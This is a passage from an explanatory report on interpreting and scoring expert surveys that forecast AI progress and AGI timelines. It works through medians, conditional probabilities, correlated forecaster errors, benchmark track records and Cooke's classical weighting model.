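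His even shorter version, which gives 2048 to 2103 as the most likely period, is less helpful because it leaves out the probabilities. Readers can't tell that the panel gave a one-in-five chance of an earlier date. He also has no evidence that readers remember two points better than one. An organiser could test this cheaply by showing different summaries to random groups of readers and asking them a week later what the experts had said.

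A second worry is that a wide band gives officials an excuse to do nothing, since waiting can seem reasonable when experts cannot say whether a milestone is ten or eighty years away. But the band also includes early dates, and officials who wait are betting that the milestone won't arrive that soon. In the example of the $1 billion programme, the government should act on a 20% chance even though the panel thinks HLMI will probably arrive later. Publishing only the median would give officials a better excuse, since 2047 is far beyond most planning periods. A shaded area alone doesn't show readers what the forecast means for them, but organisers can help by stating the probability for the years in which a decision would have to take effect.

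The most serious objection is that part of the spread's width comes from the survey itself. Adamczewski concedes that answers depend so much on wording that a purist could call expert opinion unstable and avoid the word "disagreement". An analyst can roughly estimate the size of this problem by applying the law of total variance with the answers grouped by question instead of by expert.

On average, respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 12.3% chance. If the two questions have equal weight, each average is 11.2 points from the midpoint, so the variance between the questions is 11.2², or about 125. Judging by the published percentiles, the answers have a standard deviation of about 30 points for HLMI and 20 for FAOL, so the average variance within the questions is about (900 + 400) / 2 = 650. The difference between the questions therefore accounts for about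 16% of the total variance (125 of 775).

The choice between giving years and giving probabilities adds to the spread, but people also differ widely when they answer the same question in the same format. The HLMI answers that ranged from 4% to 75% all came from a single version of the question. When respondents gave the chance that machines could do the job of a retail salesperson by 2043, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%. Some of this may be noise, since a person who answered again a week later might give a different number. Asking a small group the same question twice would show how much. Until that is done, the fairest solution is to publish the spread for each version of a question as well as for the combined result.

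### Writing the caption and reading the chart

A caption should tell readers what the line and the band show, and what the band leaves out. For Adamczewski's version of the 2023 ESPAI results, it could read:

> **When could machines do all human work better and more cheaply than people?** AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in autumn 2023. The line shows the median probability for each year: 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The shaded area contains the middle half of individual forecasts and shows how much researchers disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave less than 1% and a quarter gave more than 60%. The shading is not a margin of error, and the true date may lie outside it. The chart gives equal weight to a question about tasks (1,714 answers) and one about occupations (774 answers). The occupations question produced much later dates.

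Exact years such as 2048 and 2103 make the survey look more precise than it is, so an organiser could round them to 2050 and 2100 and recalculate the percentages for those years.

The most common fault in a chart is an undefined shaded band. In the charts discussed here, shading can mean the bootstrap interval for an average, the middle half of individual curves, or the gap between the economists' median 10% and 90% quantiles. Whiskers, the thin lines at the ends of a box plot, also vary. Grace and colleagues extend them to the furthest answer within one and a half times the width of the box, while Adamczewski ends them at the 15th and 85th percentiles.

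A chart may also leave out one of the two kinds of spread. LEAP's main charts show percentiles of the experts' median forecasts, with a note that these are not confidence intervals. If all the experts gave the same median, the lines would merge into one, however unsure each expert was. The economists' chart of productivity growth has no shading because the survey asked only for central forecasts. Its caption explains this, but without the caption, the chart would make the economists look certain.

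The scale of a chart can also mislead. LEAP draws its pooled distributions with the same peak height to make their shapes easy to compare. A wide distribution therefore covers more area than a narrow one, although both contain 100% of the probability. Cutting off an axis can hide extreme outcomes, and the economists' charts avoid this by showing the share of probability beyond each edge. Anyone who shows a sample of individual curves should say how they chose them, because a few dozen random curves can give a false impression of how common extreme views are.

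## Reading the panel's median or average

Most readers of a chart or caption remember its central number, which in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is usually a weighted median. To find it, the analysts rank the answers and add up the respondents' weights, starting from the lowest answer. The median is the answer at which the sum reaches half of the total weight. Suppose five people answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2100. The unweighted median is 2045. If the two earliest answers come from staff of top AI labs, raking might give those two people a weight of 2.25 each and the other three 0.89 each. The total weight is then 7.17, and the sum passes half of it at 2035, so the weighted median is ten years earlier than the unweighted one even though the five answers are the same.

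A weighted median divides the panel's weight in half, with one half on earlier or equal answers and the other on later or equal ones. It doesn't show how sure anyone is or how far apart the answers are.

### The median expert changes from question to question

The person with the middle answer on electricity use may have one of the highest answers on drug discovery. Sometimes no respondent wrote the middle answer. Adamczewski suggests the wording "the median expert thinks this is 20% likely by 2048", but he concedes this is a simplification because no one was asked about 2048. The 20% is the median value in 2048 of the curves he fitted to the answers.

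Medians of related questions therefore need not fit together. Suppose three experts divide 100% among three scenarios for AI progress:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Clara | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The medians add up to only 60%, while the averages add up to 100%, as they always will if each person's answers add up to 100%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives this as the reason for reporting averages on two questions about overall scenarios, so its text sometimes switches from "the median expert" to "the average expert". An analyst could instead scale the medians up so that they total 100%, but the results would no longer be the panel's middle answers.

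LEAP also asks how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10. In spring 2026, experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, leaving 30% for lower levels.

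*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises LEAP's earlier results by saying that the median expert predicts a "technology of the century". That outcome, level 8, is the middle of the spring 2026 distribution, with 35% above it and 30% below. But the experts gave it only about a one-in-three chance, so by their own figures AI is more likely to end up at some other level.

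The median answers to two LEAP questions about METR's time horizon do not match. METR tests AI systems and estimates their time horizon, which is the length of software task they can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened in April 2026, the horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave 2030 as the date by which an eight-hour horizon was 50% likely.

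If every expert had assumed a steady pace, the two medians would match, because the expert with the middle horizon would also have the middle date. So at least some experts must expect progress to slow after 2026, or have answered the two questions without comparing them. The institute could find out which by comparing each expert's two answers.

A percentage of experts can also be mistaken for a probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* states that 23% of experts expect AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. The median forecast of each of these experts is a score of 90% or more, so each gives saturation at least an even chance. Each of the other 77% gives it at most an even chance. The panel's average probability could therefore be as low as 0.23 × 50%, or 11.5%, if everyone else gave it no chance, or as high as 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 50%, or 61.5%.

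### When opinion has two clusters

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the probabilities respondents gave for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The average falls between the clusters, where there are few answers. The median has a different problem, as an invented panel of 100 people shows.

| | Answer 5% | Answer 95% | Median | Average |
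|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 49 people | 51 people | 95% | 50.9% |
| After two people change sides | 51 people | 49 people | 5% | 49.1% |

The median matches the view of about half the panel in each survey, but it falls by 90 points because two people changed their answers. The average hardly changes, but it matches nobody's view. Neither number summarizes this panel well. Readers would learn much more from a sentence such as "about half the experts consider it nearly certain by 2100, and about half nearly impossible."

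Before writing that sentence, an analyst should check that the clusters are two groups of experts with different views. ESPAI's combined curves include some respondents who gave years and others who gave probabilities, and the second group tended to give later forecasts. If most of the low cluster answered in one format and most of the high cluster in the other, the split is partly due to the question format.

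### An 80% chance of AGI, and 2050 if it happens

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It also asked them to forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median probability was 80%. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

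The panel's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median forecast gives a 20% chance that it won't, so the overall chance by any earlier year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8, or 40% for 2050.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

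The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the two published points, 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so on a straight line between them the date is 2057 or 2058.

The range changes even more than the centre. The overall chance reaches 25% in about 2042, when the conditional chance is 31.25%. It reaches 75% when the conditional chance is 93.75%, which happens in about 2091 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line from 2065 to 2100. The true curve probably flattens towards 2100, which would make that date somewhat earlier. The middle half of the overall forecast therefore covers up to about 50 years, compared with 26 years for the conditional one.

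Even these dates are rough, because 80% and 2050 are the median answers to two separate questions and may come from different people. The two panels below have the same medians on both questions. The last column multiplies each person's own answers.

| Panel | Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ada | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| | Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
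| | Clara | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| | Median | 80% | 50% | 48% |
| B | Ada | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| | Ben | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| | Clara | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| | Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels, but the median expert's overall chance is 48% on panel A and 30% on panel B. The institute has each expert's answers, so it could multiply each expert's answers together before taking the median. That would give a proper date for even odds, which may differ from 2057 by several years.

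Asking for overall probabilities directly avoids the problem, because readers don't have to multiply anything. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran in 2022, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a median of 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050.

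In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters gave the same 80% as the experts and a median year of 2047, which implies roughly 40% by 2047, about twice their 2022 figure for 2050. The 2022 tournament had a different group of people, a different question and a single judge instead of a panel vote, so the difference doesn't show that superforecasters doubled their estimate.

Anyone who quotes the LEAP forecast should also copy the definition of AGI from the questionnaire on LEAP's website, because the institute's summary post words it in two ways. In the main text, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes the forecast as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance"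 on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

The footnote's definition requires beating the best human, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. So neither definition is stricter overall. The main text's detailed definition is more likely to match what panellists saw.

The panel also decides the outcome of this question by vote, so experts' answers allow for the chance that the panel gets it wrong. This usually raises the forecast for an unlikely event. In an example from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress forecasts a 36% chance that the panel will declare it.

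For a likely event, the error goes the other way. Suppose an expert is 85% sure of AGI before 2100. As in titotal's example, she expects the panel to recognise AGI 90% of the time if it exists and to declare it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her forecast that the panel will declare AGI should then be 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2, or about 80%. The median of 80% may therefore slightly understate how likely the panel thinks AGI itself is.

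Other LEAP results also need to be quoted with their conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Quoting only the 500,000 would present a forecast for one scenario as a general prediction. A planner who wants a general prediction also needs a probability for each scenario and a forecast for moderate progress.

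### Changed minds and changed membership

When a panel's median or average moves between two surveys, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered. Suppose 100 panellists rate AI on the Technological Richter Scale, and their ratings average 8.0. Twenty of them, whose ratings averaged 7.0, drop out before the next survey. If the other 80 repeat their old answers, the panel's average rises to 8.25.

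The Forecasting Research Institute compared the Wave 1 (summer 2025) and Wave 8 (spring 2026) forecasts of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both. It calculated each person's expected level on the scale by averaging the levels, weighted by the probabilities that person gave them.

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

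Dropouts and newcomers cannot explain the rise among people who answered twice. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. If these shares refer to the 264, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. If each of those 69 people had chosen a direction by coin toss, there would be about a one in nine chance of at least 40 moving up. The large moves alone are weak evidence of a trend. The rise in the average also depends on many smaller moves, and the institute would need to publish a margin of error for readers to judge how reliable it is.

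The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%, although the average rose by only 0.20. This share can change a lot with little change in the average, because a person who gave level 7 a 36% chance and level 8 a 34% chance needs to move only a few points between them to change which level they consider most likely.

A matched comparison describes only the people who stayed in the survey. LEAP started with 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, so the 264 who stayed are about two-thirds of the original panel. If people who expected little from AI lost interest and dropped out, nobody knows whether their views also changed.

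Changes in a panel's membership can also hide changes in its members' opinions. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that its panel's 2019 forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were similar to those in the 2016 ESPAI. But among the people who had also answered in 2016, the 50% date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076.

An organiser who draws a new panel for each survey, as AI Impacts does for ESPAI, can still re-invite earlier respondents and report their answers separately.

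A median can also jump when the panel's overall concern has hardly changed, because people like round numbers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 ESPAI between 38% and 51% of respondents gave outcomes as bad as human extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. The median is at least 10% when more than half the panel answers 10% or higher, but can be 5% when the share is just under half. It can therefore double between two surveys because a few per cent of the panel moved from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who answer 10% or higher would be a steadier measure.

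### How many independent opinions a panel holds

If 339 experts made unrelated errors, most would cancel out and the panel's average would be very accurate, but experts read the same papers, follow the same benchmarks and hear the same famous forecasts. Some also adjust their answers towards what respected colleagues say. A survey's wording, the baseline it prints and the selection of respondents can add more shared errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

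Each expert's error can be split into a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. Let σ² be the variance of one expert's error and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two experts' errors. The shared part then has a variance of ρσ² and each expert's own part has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n experts divides the variance of their own parts by n but leaves the shared part as it was:

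variance of the average's error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

For example, 339 experts might each have an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

- With no correlation, the variance is 100/339, or 0.29, and the average has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.
- With a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 100 × (0.2 + 0.8/339), or about 20.2, and the standard deviation is about 4.5 points.

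The average of five independent forecasts would have a variance of 100/5 = 20, so the average of the 339 correlated forecasts is about as precise as the average of five independent ones. Inviting 1,000 experts would still leave the standard deviation at about 4.5 points. With a correlation of 0.2, no panel's average can be more precise than the average of 1/0.2 = 5 independent forecasts.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. To estimate the correlation, an analyst needs many questions with known outcomes, and nobody has those for AGI. An analyst can't estimate it from the spread of the answers, because a shared error shifts them all equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged. For the same reason, the bootstrap band around ESPAI's curves does not include shared errors.

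Forecasts that have since been checked suggest that forecasters' shared errors about AI are large. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise found that benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Adding more people from the same groups to a panel would not have corrected an error the groups shared.

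A larger team of forecasting programs (bots) also did worse than a smaller one in a contest against professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, where zero means equal performance, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Part of the reason is surely that the other 264 bots were worse, so the result doesn't measure correlation. It does show that a large number of forecasters cannot make up for poor forecasting.

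### What a simple median can still do

Correlated errors limit a panel's accuracy, but they aren't a reason to follow a single expert instead. On any question with a numerical answer, the median is at least as close to the truth as half or more of the panel's answers. If the truth is above the median, every answer at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same is true of every answer at or above the median if the truth is below it. If HLMI arrives in 2033 and five experts had predicted 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2100, the median of 2045 is off by 12 years, which is worse than the first two answers but better than the last two.

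On any one question, the median forecast is at least as close to the truth as half the panel's forecasts. The closest forecasts will often come from different people on different questions, so over many questions few individuals may be as accurate as the median. This reasoning doesn't require the panelists' errors to be independent. But if all their forecasts are far too late, the median will be too.

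The average has a comparable property:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the experts − variance of their answers

If three experts say 10, 20 and 60 years and the truth is 15, their squared errors are 25, 25 and 2,025, which average about 692. The average answer is 30 years, with a squared error of 225. The difference, about 467, is the variance of the three answers, so averaging reduces error most when experts disagree. Discussion can spread useful information, but if panellists imitate each other, they lose that disagreement without becoming more accurate. An organiser should therefore be careful about letting panellists see each other's numbers before they answer.

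The best-known practical example of combining many people's guesses is Francis Galton's 1907 study of a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the correct weight was 1,198. The competition was held at a livestock fair, where visitors had probably seen many oxen and learned their weights, but no AI researcher has seen high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrive.

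Readers also can't easily tell in advance whose answers deserve more trust than the median. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall on 38 questions with known outcomes. The simple median is a sensible default when no track record clearly separates good forecasters from bad ones.

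## Checking forecasts against what happened

An organiser can test a panel on its short-range questions long before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or any other distant milestone arrives. The simplest test is to count how often outcomes fall outside the stated quantiles. If an expert's 25% and 75% quantiles are well calibrated, about half of outcomes should fall between them, a quarter below and a quarter above. If far more than half fall outside, the expert's ranges are too narrow. If most of those fall above the range, the expert's forecasts are also too low.

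Counting how many outcomes fall inside a forecaster's ranges isn't enough to show that the forecasts are useful. Someone who gives very wide ranges for half the questions and very narrow ones for the rest will get about half the outcomes inside, but those forecasts would be useless for planning. A good score also has to reward narrow ranges that contain the outcome.

### Scoring three quantiles at once

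The lopsided penalty that encourages honest quantile answers also measures accuracy. Write τ (tau) for the probability attached to the quantile, q for the expert's answer and y for the outcome:

penalty = τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the answer

penalty = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it

A forecast's score is the sum of the penalties for its three quantiles, and lower is better. In this invented example, Ada and Ben forecast next year's best result on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems.

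| | 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles | Penalty if the result is 15% | Penalty if the result is 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10%, 14%, 20% | 1.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3 | 5.75 + 9.5 + 9.75 = 25 |
| Ben | 10%, 25%, 45% | 1.25 + 5 + 7.5 = 13.75 | 5.75 + 4 + 3 = 12.75 |

Ada does much better if the result is close to her median, and much worse if it is far above her range. Ben does about equally well either way.

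Each penalty is in the units of its question, so an analyst can't average percentage points with hours or dollars. One solution is to divide each penalty by the penalty that a simple baseline forecast, such as "nothing will change", would have received on the same question. A ratio below 1 means the expert did better than the baseline.

### Twenty questions can count as five

Suppose 12 of 20 outcomes land above an expert's 75% quantile. If the expert is well calibrated, about five should. If the questions are also independent, the chance of 12 or more is about one in a thousand, so the expert would seem to have been badly wrong.

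But suppose the 20 questions cover five topics with four questions each, and the four outcomes on a topic always rise or fall together. Twelve high outcomes then mean three of the five topics turned out high, and a well-calibrated expert has about a one in ten chance of seeing three or more. Real questions are less tightly linked, but with a correlation of 0.3 between any two, 20 questions count as only about three independent ones, by the same arithmetic as for experts with correlated errors.

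AI benchmark scores are closely linked because one better model can raise all of them in the same month. A panel that underestimated coding, mathematics and computer use in the same year may therefore have made a single mistake about the general pace of progress rather than three separate ones.

### Panels that expected too little

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to solve 12.7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes Steinhardt as saying that the result fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

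Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much closer. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell at the 66th. The MATH result was therefore slightly below his median forecast, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents both results as examples of underestimated progress.

The largest check so far comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of these had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

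| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters did badly on AI, but how badly depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If the outcomes are unrelated, multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If fast progress would produce all of them together, that chance could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43.

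Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was. The median forecasts were $4.50 per kilogram from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. An organiser therefore can't correct a panel's forecasts by assuming that forecasters always underestimate new technology.

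Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula and none that it beat the trend formula. Metaculus analyzed all the AI forecasts on its own platform and reports that the combined predictions clearly outperformed naive baselines. However, Metaculus was judging its own product, and a different set of questions can easily change a comparison of this kind.

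### The first results from LEAP

Some forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have already proved too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, which means that the score forecast for 2030 was reached about five years early.

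But the test has only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the institute's post, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The record is also the best result among many models, so it is more likely to be partly due to luck. The median expert's forecast was probably too low, but five solved problems are too few to show by how much. A quarter of the panel's superforecasters were less cautious and expected at least 60% by 2030.

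In spring 2026, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about double the previous record. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months of 2026 then remained. A further rise of 10% would reach the median expert's forecast.

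Only 23% of the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

But Astra took a corrected version of the test, and LEAP's rules require the original April 2025 problems if Epoch AI changes them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 10% as a cautious estimate of the share of faulty problems. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all those errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would score only 58% on the original. The real limit is probably higher, since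 some errors will have been harmless. Still, experts who forecast a lower score may look right in the official outcome only because faulty problems lowered the result.

### A group that came closer

Forecasters can also get benchmarks roughly right. For the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people predicted at around the start of 2025 where things would stand at the end of the year. Most were fairly new to the field, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

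| Benchmark | Best score beforehand | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which used an old figure for OpenAI and so gave a baseline of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the bolder respondents, who multiplied the baseline by three, would have forecast $19.2 billion from the correct one, still far too low. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology,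 expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

These respondents volunteered through a newsletter and social media, so they don't represent AI researchers. Their results do show that people who followed benchmarks closely could avoid the XPT's errors, at least over one year. In Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances these leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

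### Slow forecasts fail first

The record probably exaggerates how slow the forecasts were, because a forecast that was too slow can be proved wrong before its deadline. If a panel expects a score of 33% by the end of 2030 and a model reaches it in 2026, the mistake is clear four years early. If the panel expects 90% and progress stalls at 50%, nobody can be sure of the mistake until the end of 2030. A review of LEAP in 2026 will therefore find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast, even if the panel made both errors equally often. Scoring only questions whose deadline has passed avoids this bias. The XPT's benchmark questions meet that condition better than LEAP's forecasts for 2030.

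The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), by Grace and colleagues, includes forecasts for 39 specific tasks. Comparing dates only for the tasks that machines can already do would be unfair to the panel. If a panel is well calibrated, about one in four of the tasks it gives a 25% chance by 2026 should arrive by then, and each of those will look like a miss when compared with its later 50% date.

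A fairer method is to choose a year and read each task's probability for that year from its curve. If the 39 probabilities average 30%, about 12 tasks should be feasible by then. Judges who haven't seen the forecasts decide which tasks are feasible, and the analyst compares their count with the expected number and calculates a Brier score for each task. Judging feasibility is the hard part, because a task can meet ESPAI's definition even if no lab has tried it.

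### Should a near-term miss move the long-range date?

Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that the world is on a fast path to HLMI and a 70% chance that it is on a slow one. She gives HLMI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 on the fast path and 20% on the slow one, so her overall probability is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%. Next year's benchmark score then lands above the 75% quantile of her forecast for it.

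If she thought such a high score had a 60% chance on the fast path and a 10% chance on the slow one, the result is good evidence for the fast path. The probability of the fast path rises from 30% to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%, and her forecast for HLMI by 2040 rises from 35% to 56%. If she thought a high score was equally likely on both paths, she learns nothing about HLMI from it, and her forecast should stay at 35%.

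The dispute is about whether benchmark scores and HLMI have the same causes. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research, thinks they largely do. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects HLMI to take decades because he regards benchmarks as a poor guide to it. A rapid rise in scores should change Lifland's forecast much more than Erdil's.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, make this kind of adjustment to their own scenario. They found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario depicted, and an update in July 2026 put the figure at around 75%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The adjustment is transparent and easy to repeat, but it assumes that the same pace will hold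 in stages of development nobody has seen yet.

Two findings support not adjusting long-range forecasts based on short-range accuracy. In the XPT, the correlations between people's short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither result is conclusive. The XPT comparison was about the risk of catastrophe and drew on many questions unrelated to AI, and the AI Digest comparison covered a single year, which offers few independent outcomes.

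Both findings concern which forecasters to believe, but a miss shared by nearly the whole panel raises a different problem. If most members relied on an assumption that has failed, such as slow gains in mathematics, their long-range dates should move even though no member has proved to be a better forecaster than the rest. The organiser should show panellists their earlier forecasts beside the outcomes and ask the long-range question again, rather than correct the dates for them. Those who think benchmarks are irrelevant can then keep their dates and explain why.

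### Cooke's classical model

The best-known form of performance weighting is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes how it works. The experts first answer seed questions, which are questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. They usually give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible outcomes into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

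The calibration score compares these probabilities with the shares of outcomes that actually fell into the intervals. If p stands for the stated probabilities, s for the actual shares and M for the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates:

2M × Σ s ln(s / p)

The result is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score below 0.05 suggests that the expert's quantiles don't match the probabilities assigned to them.

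The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, it compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over the whole plausible range:

Σ f ln(f / r)

Here f is the probability of an interval and r is the share of the range it covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The analyst averages the information score over all the questions, then multiplies it by the calibration score. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off get a weight of zero. The others get weights in proportion to this product.

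Here is a made-up panel with ten seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05:

| Expert | Outcomes in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
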